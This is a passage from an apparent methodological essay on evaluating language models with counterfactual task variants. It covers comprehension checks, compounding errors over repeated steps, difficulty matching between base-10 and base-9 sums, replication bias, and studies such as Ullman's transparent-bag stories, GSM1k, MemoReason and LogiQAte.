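The Python check is a good one. A typical question asks for `"qrstu"[4]`, which is "u" in Python and "t" in ThonPy, the version with one-based indexing. Wu and colleagues worry that the check is too hard, since a model has to evaluate a small program to answer it, and a low score might reflect trouble with that step. GPT-3.5's results largely rule this out, because it did well on these checks in Python and badly in ThonPy, which suggests that it could evaluate the commands but had trouble with the new indexing.

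ThonPy also changes list positions, the commands `range` and `enumerate`, and how a program selects part of a list, so a single check score doesn't show which change caused the errors. The prompt compares ThonPy with MATLAB and R, which also count from 1. But in those languages a selection up to position 2 includes the second element, while in ThonPy `"abc"[:2]` gives only "a". A model that relied on the comparison would get this wrong, and a separate score for each type of command would show where the errors were.

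The chess check is too easy. The prompt explains that knights start where bishops normally do, so the model only has to name the squares. The check doesn't test whether it can move a piece from its new square. A better check would ask whether a knight can go to g3 on White's first move. A knight can do this from f1 in the altered set-up, but not in ordinary chess. This question still takes only one step, but the model has to apply the rule instead of restating it.

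In SET, each card shows one, two or three copies of a symbol with a certain colour, shape and shading. Three cards form a valid set if, for each of these four features, they are all alike or all different. The variant reverses the rule for number, so exactly two cards must have the same number of symbols. A check should require applying the whole rule once, and asking whether three given cards form a valid set does this. However, the invalid examples are three cards picked at random. Only about one random trio in 79 is valid even under the ordinary rule, so "no" is nearly always the right answer for these trios under either rule. A better invalid example would be a set that is valid in the ordinary game, such as one blue striped oval, two red striped squiggles and three green striped diamonds.

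For the drawings, the model had to add a line at the top of the picture and flip or rotate it along with the object. The line is a good check because it shows whether the model followed the instruction in that same drawing. In some of GPT-4's drawings the line is in the right place but the house is still upright, so the model had read the instruction and applied it to only part of the picture. However, the line ends up at the bottom whether the model flips the picture or rotates it by 180 degrees. A dot in the top left corner would distinguish the two, because a flip moves it to the bottom left and a rotation moves it to the bottom right.

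Wu and colleagues also used this check to choose between two versions of the drawing prompt, giving each model the version that led to higher accuracy on the check. For GPT-4 and GPT-3.5, the other version lowered check accuracy by more than 20%. This is a sensible use of a check because it improves how the rule is stated without tuning the prompt to the task itself.

The compass check is the weakest of the five because a model can pass it by copying. The prompt lists the new coordinates of north, south, east and west, and the model has to repeat them in its answer. GPT-4 repeated them perfectly but placed all the objects in a room correctly only 9% of the time, below the 17% expected from random placement.

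### One application and many

Even a well-designed check usually applies the rule once, while an item in the main task may apply it many times. Suppose a model applies the rule correctly 95% of the time, an item needs four applications, and errors are independent. The expected score is

$$0.95^4 \approx 0.81,$$

so the model would lose about 19 points without any fault in its reasoning. To keep the loss to 5 points, it would have to apply the rule correctly 98.7% of the time. Showing that with the usual 95% confidence would take 234 check questions without a single error.

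This changes how to interpret some of the 2023 results. A two-digit sum in base 9 needs the new carrying rule once or twice. The lowest rate of correct carrying that fits GPT-4's check score is 80%, and at that rate it should have got at least 64% of the sums right. It got 38.6%, compared with 98.2% in base 10. Unreliable carrying could explain up to 34 points of the 60-point gap. Something else must explain the rest, perhaps that adding a column such as 7 + 6 is harder than counting on from 8.

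For ThonPy, the same arithmetic could explain the whole fall in GPT-4's score on full programs, from 73.5% to 24.8%. GPT-4 got 90.9% of the checks right. If it handled each use of the altered indexing with the same accuracy, eleven or twelve independent uses per program would be enough. Many of the programs loop over lists, so a dozen uses is quite possible, although nobody has published a count.

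The formula is only a reference point, because errors are rarely independent. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use the same model to work out how many steps $H$ a model can complete before its chance of a perfect run falls below $s$:

$$H_s(p) \approx \frac{\ln s}{\ln p},$$

where $p$ is its accuracy on one step. At 95% per step, the chance of a perfect run falls below half at the 14th step. They then tested the assumption with a task that needs no planning. The model gets a list of words with a number attached to each, and at every turn it looks up one word and adds its number to a running total.

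All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had less than a 50% chance of still being error-free by the 15th. Accuracy on single turns fell as the run went on. It fell further when the researchers planted wrong totals in the earlier turns, so earlier errors made later ones more likely. A check that applies the rule once measures accuracy on the first step and would overstate accuracy on later ones. Models trained to reason before answering were mostly unaffected by earlier errors. GPT-5 could handle more than 2,100 additions in a single turn, so recent models should lose little accuracy over repeated steps wherever they apply the altered rule as reliably as a familiar one. Sinha and colleagues conclude that failures of execution shouldn't count as failures of reasoning. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of long tasks, also treats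 the formula as a textbook simplification that doesn't hold in practice.

Errors can also cluster on particular inputs. *LEAD* (2026) reports that a model that consistently gets one step wrong fails the whole task, even with a majority vote over many attempts. A model could score 95% on the check and still have this problem, for example if it carries correctly everywhere except from 88 to 100. Breaking down check errors by input would reveal it.

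A longer check deals with both problems. Asking a model to count from 25 to 41 in base 9 makes it carry twice, at 28 and 38, without adding larger numbers. The designer can give the check as many carries as a typical task item has, then compare the model's scores on the check and the task.

### Reading the check and the task together

The designer should decide what counts as a pass before running the test, preferably based on the number of applications an item needs. There are then four possible results.

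| Check | Variant | What it means | What to do next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass | Pass | The model took in the rule and can do the task under it, perhaps by translating back to the default | Test a less familiar rule if the claim is about generality |
| Pass | Fail | Misreading the rule is an unlikely cause; overfitting, extra difficulty, side demands and repeated application remain | Compare with a longer check and match difficulty |
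| Fail | Fail | The model may not have taken in the rule, so the gap says little about its skill at the task | Reword the rule and run both again |
| Fail | Pass | The check is faulty, or the items can be solved without the rule | Inspect the check, and see whether the old rule gives the same answers |

For example, GPT-3.5 passed the comprehension check in base 8 but failed the variant itself. It got 96.5% of the checks right, so it got at least 93% of those that involve a carry right. But it got only 12.6% of the base-8 sums right, compared with 99% in base 10.

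The task on English word order had a faulty check. In one variant the object comes first and the subject last, so "anna saw john" means that John saw Anna. The check asked models to restore the normal order, using sentences that make sense either way round so that models couldn't rely on plausibility. Claude 1.3 got 99% of these checks right with the plain prompt but only 8% with step-by-step prompting, where it often copied the sentence unchanged. On the main task, finding the subject and verb of longer sentences in this order, its accuracy was 59% with the plain prompt and 62% with step-by-step prompting. It is unlikely to have lost its grasp of the rule while its accuracy on the task rose slightly, so the fault was probably in how it answered the check.

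With joint checks, dropping every item on which the model failed the check and analysing the rest can bias the comparison. Suppose a test has 50 easy and 50 hard items, and that when a model applies the rule correctly, it solves all the easy items and 60% of the hard ones, in both the default task and the variant. Its default score is 80%. In the variant it fails to apply the rule on half of the hard items, failing both the check and the item, so it solves 50 easy and 15 hard items and scores 65%. Dropping the 25 items with failed checks leaves 65 correct answers out of 75, or 87%. The model now seems to do better on the variant than on the default task, but only because a third of the remaining items are hard instead of half.

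Dropping the same 25 items from the default task would make the comparison fair in this example, since the default score on the remaining 75 is also 87%. But the comparison would still be unfair when passing a check partly reflects luck or care in that particular answer, because the default answers haven't been filtered this way. Different models would also be scored on different sets of items. It is safer to report the score on all items with the filtered score beside it, and to use a separate set of checks to decide whether a model's result on a given variant is usable.

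Wu and colleagues kept all their results, including those with low comprehension check scores. They accepted that misunderstanding was a confound in those cases but gave two reasons to suspect overfitting anyway. One was the size of some gaps between scores on the original and altered tasks. For addition, this argument is weaker than it looks, because a model that ignored the stated base and worked in base 10 would get every one of their sums wrong. Claude 1.3 fell from 98.7% to 0.9% and did no better on the check than a model answering in base 10 would, which is about what ignoring the instruction would produce.

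Their other, better reason is that a model that passes the check in the default world and fails it in the variant is already showing a bias towards the default. This is a kind of overfitting, but it affects how the model interprets numbers. It doesn't show whether the model could add in base 9 if it interpreted the numbers as base 9. Counting how many wrong answers match the base-10 result would help to answer that. GPT-3.5's results in base 8 are much better evidence for their main claim about addition than Claude's in base 9.

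### The transparent bag: a change and its consequences

A model can apply the altered rule in a number-base task almost directly, but a small change to a story about people may affect the answer only through a chain of everyday inferences. A model can understand such a change and still miss what follows from it.

The best-known case comes from Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*. Theory of mind is the ability to work out what others believe, want and know. In one version of a classic test, a bag full of popcorn is labelled "chocolate", and Sam, who can't see inside, reads the label. Sam should believe that the bag contains chocolate, and GPT-3.5 gave that continuation a probability of 99%. Ullman then made the bag transparent, so Sam could see the popcorn, but GPT-3.5 still gave "chocolate" a probability of 95%.

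Other alterations had the same effect. GPT-3.5 still predicted that Sam would believe the bag held chocolate when she couldn't read (98%), when a trusted friend had told her about the popcorn (97%), and when she had filled the bag and written the label herself (87%). In a related story, Mark moves a cat from a basket to a box while John is away, and the model predicted that Mark himself would think the cat was still in the basket (99%). Ullman argues that such failures should outweigh a high average score. He compares them to a failure on 213 × 261, which would show that a machine with perfect scores on small products hadn't learned to multiply.

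He had no comprehension check for the alterations, and he acknowledges that failure on one of the stories could reflect poor understanding of the scene or of spatial relations instead of poor theory of mind. The result also depended on the question. When the story went on to say that Sam was delighted and loved eating what she had found, GPT-3.5 favoured "popcorn", the right answer, by 58% to 36%. An earlier version of the paper had reported the opposite because of a stray double space in the prompt. Each alteration had only one story, so an error that small could reverse a finding.

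*Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL* (Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues, 2024) tested which step the models were missing. The study took 14 stories with a transparent container and added one consequence of the transparency at a time. In one story, Anna finds a container of ice cream labelled "jam", is delighted, and loves eating either ice cream or jam. Each model answered every story 20 times. The table gives the percentage of correct answers, where guessing would score 50.

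| Wording of the story | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 22.1 | 20.4 |
| ... and anyone can see inside it | 18.9 | 20.4 |
| She reads the label, then looks at the container | 37.1 | 40.4 |
| ... and recognizes what is inside | 54.3 | 89.6 |
| Control: ... and recognizes what the label says | not run | 27.1 |
| Control: ... and visualizes what is inside | not run | 55.7 |

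Explaining the word "transparent" made no difference, so asking "Can people see into the container?" would probably have been the wrong check, or at least an insufficient one. GPT-4 improved a little when the story had Anna look at the container, and a great deal when it had her recognize the contents. The two controls rule out simpler explanations for most of the gain. The label control has the same length and differs by only a few words, and the visualizing control also mentions her state of mind. But visualizing alone raised the score by 35 points, so some of the improvement didn't come from supplying the missing inference.

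This result only partly clears GPT-4 of a theory-of-mind failure, because the helpful sentence supplies some of the answer. As Pi and colleagues point out, working out what someone knows from what they can see is a large part of theory of mind. Once the story has established that Anna knows about the ice cream, the model only has to connect her delight with that knowledge. GPT-4 could do this, scoring 90%, but its 20% without the hint shows that it didn't work out unaided what Anna knew. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, likewise reports that spelling out such implications removes many of the errors on Ullman's stories.

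A designer can fix this by checking each link in turn: whether the container is transparent, whether Anna can see the contents, what she thinks is inside, and what she loves eating. The designer also has to decide in advance which questions check comprehension and which belong to the task. If the test is whether a model can infer what someone knows from what they can see, asking what Anna thinks is inside is part of the task, and a wrong answer counts as failing the test. If the test is whether a model can connect what someone knows with how they feel, the same question is a comprehension check.

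### Checks in work from 2025 and 2026

Recent studies seldom include a full comprehension check, though several contain something close to one. Yang and colleagues split counterfactual reasoning into stages, asking for the new value of the changed condition in the third and for the outcome in the fourth. Models were generally good at naming the new value but did worse on the outcome, where GPT-5 scored 82.7 out of 100 on the number-base items and 71.5 on program output, and Llama 4 Scout scored 52.4 and 41.2. The researchers gave each model the correct answers to the earlier stages before the fourth, so failing to notice the change can't explain these scores. But naming the new value, like naming the squares of the swapped chess pieces, shows only that the model found the change in the text, not that it could apply it even once.

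The base-7 experiment in *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* has no separate comprehension check. Its prompt includes the digits and the carrying rule, which makes a misunderstanding less likely but doesn't show whether one occurred. The easiest problems are one-digit sums, such as 5 + 6, which is 14 in base 7 and 11 in base 10. The digits run from 1 to 6, and the two bases give different answers for the 21 of 36 possible pairs that add up to 7 or more. Accuracy on those pairs alone could serve as a comprehension check.

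In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, three doctoral students read 50 of the altered questions and judged 93% of them unambiguous, meaning that the new rule was explicit and clearly overrode the usual one. This is useful evidence about the questions, but a small model may still miss a rule that doctoral students find clear, and this check can't show whether it does.

*Can a Cacheable Decision Model Follow Rules?* (2026) proposes a stricter control for a model that picks an action from a list according to a written rule. The evaluator keeps the facts and options fixed and changes only the rule, so that a different option becomes correct. In two further runs, the evaluator first deletes the rule, then replaces it with one from another item. The researchers have not yet run this control, so they don't claim that their model follows rules. The control would be easy to apply to number bases, since 27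 + 62 is 89 in base 10, 100 in base 9 and 111 in base 8. A model that uses the stated base should give each of these answers when the prompt names that base, and 89 when the prompt names no base.

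## Matching the difficulty of the default task and the variant

A model can pass a thorough comprehension check for base 9 and still do worse in that base because the sums take more work. For example, 27 + 62 is 100 in base 9 and needs two carries, but in base 10 it needs none. An evaluator who gives a model this sum in both bases is comparing an easy sum with a harder one. A fairer base 10 sum would be 38 + 62, which also comes to 100 and carries in both columns.

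Wu and colleagues designed their variants to keep the general reasoning procedure of the default task, but that doesn't guarantee equal difficulty. Psychologists found decades ago that two problems with the same logical structure can differ greatly in how hard they are.

### One puzzle in several disguises

The best-known experiments used the Tower of Hanoi. In its simplest form the puzzle has three pegs and three discs of different sizes, and the solver moves one disc at a time without ever putting a larger disc on a smaller one. There are 27 possible arrangements, and the rules determine which of them a single move connects. A problem isomorph is a puzzle with a different story but the same map of arrangements and moves. (Test designers use "isomorph" more loosely, for items that differ only in incidental features.)

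Two of the disguises involve three monsters of different sizes, each of which should end up with a globe of its own size. *Processing Constraints and Problem Difficulty* (Kotovsky and Kushmerick, 1991) gives the rules of both. In the "Monster Move" version, the monsters pass globes to each other. A monster with two globes may pass on only the larger one, and never to a monster that holds a globe larger than the one being passed. The monsters correspond to the pegs and the globes to the discs.

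In the "Monster Change" version, the monsters keep their globes but change the globes' sizes. If two globes are the same size, only the larger monster may change its globe, and no monster may give its globe the same size as a larger monster's. The monsters correspond to the discs, and the three possible globe sizes correspond to the pegs.

People took about twice as long to solve the Change version as the Move version. Kotovsky, Hayes and Simon (1985), in *Why Are Some Problems Hard?*, then tested a wider range of versions of the same puzzle. The hardest took people 29.4 minutes, about 16 times as long as the easiest, the ordinary puzzle with discs and pegs, which took 1.8 minutes.

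Their explanation starts with how hard it is to check whether a move is legal. In the Move version, people quickly compared two globes held by the same monster, but took longer when different monsters held them, because they had to remember one globe while looking at the other. In the Change version, they had to imagine the new size before comparing it, which gave them one more thing to remember. The Change version's rules were also harder to keep in mind. Kotovsky and Kushmerick put the initial memory load of the two main rules at three and four items in the Move version, and at four and five in the Change version.

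These differences added only a little time to each move, too little to account directly for the solution times. The larger effect was on planning. People first explored for a long time, making slow moves that brought them no closer to the goal, and then finished at about the same fast pace in every version. Planning even two moves ahead requires remembering a subgoal, a rule and several imagined globes at once. The harder versions overloaded people's memory until they had learned the rules well enough to free some of it. Kotovsky and Kushmerick modelled this with a working memory that holds about five items and quickly starts losing them when it has to hold more.

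So a slightly heavier load on each step can multiply the difficulty of the whole problem. The shortest solution is the same length in both monster versions, so counting steps, a designer's natural first check, would have missed the difference.

These ratios don't carry over to language models, which can reread the prompt and write down intermediate results. The ratios don't hold for people in every format either. When people in a later experiment solved such puzzles by manipulating a display on a workstation, the difference between easy and hard versions was much smaller. Changing only the characters doesn't seem to affect difficulty. When psychologists replaced the missionaries and cannibals of a river-crossing puzzle with men and elves, solution times didn't measurably change.

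### From a list of features to a matched set

A designer can start by solving one default item and its variant by hand, writing out every step, and listing the differences. The list for 27 + 62 follows.

| Feature | Base 10 | Base 9 | How to equate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steps | No carries | Two carries | Draw sums with the same carries in the same columns |
| Length of the numbers | Two digits each | Two digits each | Already equal |
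| Length of the answer | Two digits | Three digits | Match carries in the left column |
| Things to remember | Nothing between columns | A carried 1 | Match carries in the right column, and let the model write out its working in both bases |
| Symbols | 0 to 9 | 0 to 8 | Avoid bases that need letters, or leave out sums that contain them |
| Answer format | One number | One number | Use the same request and the same scoring program |

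Next, the designer matches these features while generating the sums. They choose a profile, such as "two-digit numbers, carry in the right column only", and have a program draw random sums in each base until enough fit that profile. Repeating this for several profiles gives two sets with the same mix of profiles and lets the evaluator compare scores within each one.

To check the match, the designer should compare the full distributions of features in the two sets, not just the averages, and include features not used in the selection. For example, two sets could both average one carry per sum, with every sum in one set carrying once, and half the sums in the other carrying twice and the rest not at all.

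It also helps to check which features predict errors in the default task, because a difference between the two versions is less worrying if it involves a feature that has no effect there. This only works if the model makes enough mistakes, so GPT-4's four-digit sums in base 10 would be more useful than its nearly perfect two-digit ones. The analysis can't prove that the two versions are equally hard, because a feature that has no effect in the default task may still matter in the variant.

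For arithmetic, a designer could train a small model from scratch on equal numbers of base-9 and base-10 examples. The model's exposure to the two bases would be about equal, so any difference in its scores would suggest that one base is harder. This isn't practical for most tasks, so designers usually test people instead.

### Counting carries in base 9

Suppose a designer draws every digit from 0 to 8, so that the same addition problems are valid in both base 9 and base 10. Of the 81 possible pairs of digits in the right column, 36 add up to at least 9 and so carry in base 9, but only 28 add up to at least 10 and so carry in base 10. The right column therefore carries in 44% of the base-9 problems and 35% of the base-10 problems.

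Letting each base use all its own digits almost removes this difference. In base $b$, the share of digit pairs that carry is

$$\frac{b(b-1)/2}{b^2}=\frac{b-1}{2b},$$

which is 45% in base 10 and 44.4% in base 9. The table extends the count to whole two-digit sums, assuming that every two-digit number is equally likely.

| How the sums are drawn | No carry | One carry | Two carries | Average carries | Three-digit answers |
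|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 10, digits 0 to 9 | 24.4% | 46.1% | 29.4% | 1.05 | 60.0% |
| Base 10, digits 0 to 8 only | 36.8% | 43.8% | 19.4% | 0.83 | 48.1% |
| Base 9, all sums | 24.3% | 45.8% | 29.9% | 1.06 | 61.1% |
| Base 9, only sums whose answer differs from base 10 | 0% | 60.6% | 39.4% | 1.39 | 80.7% |

Wu and colleagues drew the sums for each base separately, which avoids the mismatch in the second row. But they required the answer to differ from the base-10 answer, which removes every base-9 sum without a carry. If they drew their numbers uniformly, they compared the first row with the last, so the base-9 sums had about a third more carries and considerably longer answers.

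The authors worried that base 9 might be harder because its sums have more digits on average. The table suggests that almost all of this difference in length comes from the filter. Without the filter, 61.1% of base-9 answers have three digits, compared with 60.0% in base 10.

It is better to match the two bases by removing the carry-free sums from the base-10 set as well than by putting them back in the variant set. These sums have the same answer in both bases, so putting them back would let a model that ignored the base completely score 24%. Once they are removed, the designer can draw, for example, a third of the sums in each base with a carry in the right column only, a third with a carry in the left column only, and a third with both. This also matches the lengths of the answers, because the sum of two two-digit numbers has three digits exactly when the left column carries.

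Giving the base-10 set the same mix of carries as the base-9 set would have lowered GPT-4's base-10 score by only about 0.6 points, even if all its errors were on sums with carries. The gap between its base-10 and base-9 scores was about 60 points.

### Bracketing the default

Choosing the right sums can't remove every difference in difficulty. Base 9 has one digit fewer than base 10, and base 11 has one more, usually written as a letter. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that base 11 could be considered harder because of its extra digit, or base 9 because its numbers are longer. Bracketing, which tests a variant on either side of the default, partly addresses this problem.

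If having more digit symbols makes a base harder, models should do better in base 9 than in base 10. If needing more digits to write a number makes it harder, they should do better in base 11 than in base 10. The models did worse in both bases than in base 10, which fits a difference in familiarity but neither of these explanations.

Both explanations could still be right, with length lowering the score in base 9 and the letter lowering it in base 11. Once the carries match, the count of three-digit answers makes length a weak explanation for base 9. For base 11, a designer can leave out sums that contain the letter. For example, 27 + 65 can stay because it is 92 in base 10 and 91 in base 11, since 7 + 5 is one more than eleven, and neither version contains a letter. There is some evidence that the letters matter. GPT-4 did worse in bases 11 and 16 with one worked example in the prompt than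 with none, and the authors suspect that the letter digits are the cause.

In a second comparison, all four models did better in bases 8 and 16 than in bases 9 and 11. Distance from base 10 can't explain this, because 8 and 16 are further from 10. Familiarity may explain it, because bases 8 and 16 are much more common in computing and therefore probably in training text. The pattern also can't come from a difficulty that steadily rises or falls with the size of the base, because 8 is the smallest of these bases and 16 the largest.

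This is good evidence that familiarity matters, although the size of the effect varies. GPT-3.5 scored less than three points higher in base 8 than in base 9, a difference of only about two standard errors. It also did much better on the comprehension check for base 8 than for base 9, so some of its advantage may have come from understanding the base rather than from practice in adding.

The method works less well for the guitar task. GPT-4 did best on "drop-D", a popular tuning that lowers one string, which fits the familiarity explanation. For the other altered guitar and ukulele tunings, scores generally fell as the tuning moved further from the standard one. But tunings further from the standard may be both less common and harder to work out, so this trend doesn't show whether unfamiliarity or difficulty lowered the scores.

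### When the variant may take an extra step

Matching the items doesn't make the tasks equally hard if the solver takes more steps in the variant. The authors worried that a model might recall a melody's note in the usual key and then shift it to the new one. A designer can estimate how much difficulty the extra step adds by testing it separately. For example, the model could be asked which note replaces E when a tune in C major moves up to D major (F sharp).

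If a model recalls the right note with probability $p$ and shifts a note correctly with probability $q$, and the errors are independent, it should get both steps right with probability $pq$. A model that recalls 80% of notes and shifts 90% correctly would score 72% in the new key. If its variant score is close to 72%, the extra step can account for the whole gap, while a score well below that would suggest another cause.

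In the original test's comprehension check, the model had to name a given note of the new scale, such as the third. This shows whether a model knows the scale but not how reliably it shifts notes, so it can't be used to estimate $q$.

### New problems matched as a group: GSM1k

In many tests, researchers can't pair each item with a variant that has the same steps, but they can match two whole sets of items. Zhang, Da and colleagues (2024) did this in *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* to check whether models had memorized GSM8K, a popular set of school word problems. They commissioned GSM1k, a set of about 1,200 new problems in the same style, and made the two sets comparable in the number of solution steps, the size of the answers and the share of problems that people could solve.

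The first version of the paper reported drops of up to 13% on the new problems, and the revised version reported drops of up to 8%. Several model families, including Phi and Mistral, did worse at almost all sizes. Many of the strongest models showed little or no drop. Models that assigned a higher probability to the text of GSM8K problems tended to have larger drops, which is evidence that memorization partly explains them.

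Comparing score drops across models helps to check whether the two sets match in difficulty. If the new problems were simply harder, models of similar ability should all have lost about the same amount. When two models have similar scores on GSM8K and only one drops on GSM1k, extra difficulty is a poor explanation for the difference. The near-zero gaps of the strongest models are weaker evidence that the sets are equally hard, because a small increase in difficulty would barely lower the score of a model that solves almost everything.

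GSM1k changes no rule, so it tests only for recall of published problems.

### The same template with real or invented facts: MemoReason

Pairing is easier when both versions come from the same template. In *MemoReason*, Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2026) took the introductions of 100 Wikipedia articles on famous subjects, such as the Apollo programme, and wrote 12 questions for each. They then made ten versions of each article by replacing the people, places, dates and numbers with invented ones, which gave them 12,000 questions to compare with the original 1,200.

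The replacements had to follow rules, and people checked them for each article. If the original reports fourteen casualties, nine injured and five dead, the new numbers must also add up. Events must stay in the same order, and new numbers must stay close to the old ones, which rules out implausible values such as an age of 800. These rules keep the documents coherent and keep much of what affects a question's difficulty similar to the original.

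Tighidet and colleagues point out that CofCa, an earlier benchmark, used different questions for its real and invented documents. The drop in performance between the two could therefore have come entirely from a difference in the questions. In *MemoReason*, each question has the same wording in both versions, apart from the replaced facts, and requires the same operations.

The researchers tested nine models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6. Every model did significantly worse with the invented documents on reasoning questions whose answers change with the replaced facts. The clearest drops, often around 10 points, were on questions that required inference instead of calculation. The table shows the change in score, in percentage points, for three of the smaller models.

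| Model | Reasoning questions, new answer | Look-up questions, new answer | Reasoning questions, same answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3 7B Think | −8.1 | −9.3 | −3.2 |
| OLMo-3 7B Instruct | −7.8 | −6.0 | −6.0 |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −7.0 | −7.0 | −3.3 |

The second column affects how to interpret the first, because these three models lost about as much on look-up questions as on reasoning questions. Look-up questions ask for something that the document states outright, so they need hardly any reasoning. Familiar facts clearly helped the models, but for these three there is little sign that the facts helped with reasoning more than with plain reading. Invented names may be harder to read and copy, which would be a side demand that the template can't remove.

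The numbers aren't perfectly matched in difficulty either. A replacement number close to the original may be less round or require a carry that the original didn't, so subtracting one date from another may be slightly harder in an invented document. Averaging over ten versions reduces the effect of any one unusual set of numbers, but it wouldn't remove a consistent difference, for example if real documents contain rounder numbers.

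When models failed on an invented document, they rarely gave the answer from the real one. Tighidet and colleagues conclude that models mostly don't recall a stored answer instead of reasoning. This rules out a common form of recitation, but a model could still rely on its memory only when that memory agrees with the document. That would raise the default score without showing up in the errors on the variant.

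### Equivalent wording with extra work: LogiQAte

Rewording a task can preserve the answer but make the task much longer. *Don't Judge a Book by its Cover* (Borah, Ghosh and colleagues, 2026) introduces LogiQAte, a benchmark of 1,108 questions that disguise logic problems, family puzzles, number series and walking routes. Each disguised question is meant to be logically equivalent to its original. The table shows accuracy without worked examples in the prompt.

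| Task | What the rewording adds | GPT-5 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Double negatives and other equivalent forms | 98 → 56 | 86 → 74 |
| Family relations | Longer chains of relatives, at two levels | 52 → 46 → 45 | 57 → 37 → 27 |
| Number series | A code of planet names or strings of characters | 77 → 60 | 24 → 4 |
| Walking routes | Detours that cancel out | 64 → 44 | 29 → 14 |

The paper concludes that models rely on surface patterns instead of understanding. Most of its rewordings also add work for a solver that understands everything. One route goes 5 km north and 3 km east. The reworded version goes 6 km north, 4 km east, 6 km south, 3 km east, 4 km west and 5 km north. Both end at the same place, but the solver has to track six movements instead of two. In one number series, planets stand for digits, and the solver has to decode sixteen of them before looking for the pattern.

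A matched control would make the default task take as much work as the variant. For the two-part route with detours, the control would be an ordinary six-part route in which nothing cancels out. For the number series, the designer could test decoding separately, as with shifting notes between keys. If models do as badly on the ordinary long route as on the disguised one, length explains the drop rather than the disguise.

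Borah and colleagues report that two human evaluators averaged up to 99% on both the original and disguised questions. Scores this close to the maximum can hide a large difference in effort. The differences in the Tower of Hanoi experiments appeared in solution times, so timing the evaluators would have been more informative.

Some of the rewordings aren't equivalent to the originals. In one family puzzle, V points to a boy and describes him as the son of the only son of V's grandfather, which makes the boy V's brother. The disguised version replaces "my grandfather" with "my great-grandfather's only grandson". That person is V's father, so the boy is now one generation below V. GPT-5 answered that he is V's son, which is right if V is a man. The answer key still lists "brother", and the paper presents the model's reply as an error.

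The paper's more direct evidence of memorization is also weak. The researchers applied a method for detecting training text to Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, and it gave stronger signs of memorization for the disguised questions than for the originals. But the disguised questions were the newly written ones, so the method was probably responding to something else, such as their unusual or repetitive wording.

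### Matching on noisy measurements

A designer who can't count what makes an item hard can instead measure its difficulty and pair items with similar results, but this matching can itself produce a gap in scores. In the best-known case, from image recognition, researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They tried to match the new set to the original by "selection frequency", the share of people who agreed that a picture fitted its label. Models scored 11 to 14 points lower on the new pictures.

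*Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) showed that this matching was biased. Only a limited number of people judged each picture, so the measured frequencies had considerable random error. Correcting for the bias left only an estimated 3.6 points of an 11.7-point drop unexplained.

An example shows how the bias arises. Suppose people solve an easy question 90% of the time and a hard one 60% of the time. The old test is 80% easy questions, while the pool of possible new questions is 40% easy. Five people try each question, and the designer matches old and new questions by how many of the five succeed.

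Consider the questions that exactly four people solved. An easy question has a 33% chance of this result and a hard one has a 26% chance. Out of every 100 old questions, about 26 easy and 5 hard ones end up in this group. Out of every 100 new candidates, about 13 easy and 16 hard ones do. Both groups have a measured solve rate of 80%, but their true rates are

$$0.84\times 90\%+0.16\times 60\%\approx 85\%$$

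for the old questions and

$$0.46\times 90\%+0.54\times 60\%\approx 74\%$$

for the new ones. Many of the new questions got into the group because hard questions happened to have a lucky result.

If the designer matches the whole test in this way, the old and new sets both have a measured solve rate of 84%, but the true rate of the new set is only 77%. A model that had never seen either test, and was exactly as good as the people, would therefore score about 7 points lower on the new set. If the candidate pool were easier than the old test, the bias would go the other way and could hide a real gap.

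Having more people try each question reduces the bias. A simple way to detect it is to give both finished sets to a fresh group of people, whose results played no part in the selection. In the example, the fresh group would solve 84% of the old questions and 77% of the new ones, which would reveal the mismatch. Matching on exact counts, such as carries, avoids the problem because a program counts them without chance errors.

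The same bias affects the common shortcut of altering only the default items that the model has already solved. Suppose a model has an 80% chance of solving each of 100 items. It gets about 80 right, and the evaluator keeps those. If the evaluator gave the model the same 80 items again unchanged, it would solve only about 64, so its score would fall from 100% to 80%. Fresh attempts at the default items give a fair baseline for the altered ones.

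## Removing side demands: the dispute over letter-string analogies

Matching difficulty works for sums in two bases because both versions use the same operations. It helps less when the variant needs an ability that the default task hardly uses, such as counting positions in an unfamiliar list. Between 2023 and 2025, several researchers argued in print over whether this kind of side demand had produced a well-known performance gap.

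The puzzles in this dispute are letter-string analogies. If abcd changes to abce, what should ijkl change to? Most people answer ijkm, because the last letter moves one place along the alphabet. The answer ijke also fits a rule ("replace the last letter with e"), but people usually find it less natural. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter proposed these puzzles in the 1980s as a simplified setting for studying how people see one situation as similar to another.

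Webb, Holyoak and Lu (2022), in *Emergent Analogical Reasoning in Large Language Models*, gave such puzzles to GPT-3 and to 57 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. The puzzles used six kinds of change: adding the next letter, replacing the last letter with its successor, replacing the first with its predecessor, removing a doubled letter, repairing a wrong letter, and sorting. GPT-3's odds of a correct answer were 1.76 times the students', so if the students had been right half the time, GPT-3 would have been right 64% of the time. The researchers concluded that large language models had acquired a general ability to reason by analogy without training on the task.

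### Reordered alphabets

In *Response*, a critique first posted in 2023, Hodel and West (2024) suspected that GPT-3's training text contained similar puzzles. They told the model to use a shuffled alphabet, xylkwbfztnjrqahvgmuopdicse. In this alphabet, if bfzt changes to bfzn, then pdic should change to pdis. They also widened the step from one letter to two, so if qahv changes to qahm, then kwbf should change to kwbt.

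GPT-3 answered 50 items of each kind. With both alterations it scored below 10% on four of the six kinds, while 121 students at the University of Washington did about as well as on the original puzzles. GPT-3 came close to its original scores only on removing doubled letters and sorting. Hodel and West point out that neither requires finding a new letter in the alphabet. They treat these two results as a sign that GPT-3 could process the new alphabet, but the results are equally consistent with GPT-3 having trouble looking letters up.

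The wider step also lowered GPT-3's scores in the ordinary alphabet, on every kind of item except removing doubled letters, so some of the fall came from the step and not from the reordering. As a comprehension check, Hodel and West used the reordered alphabet with the usual step of one. They accepted any score of at least 30% of the original, so a fall from 90% to 27% would have passed. GPT-3 still failed this check on predecessor items.

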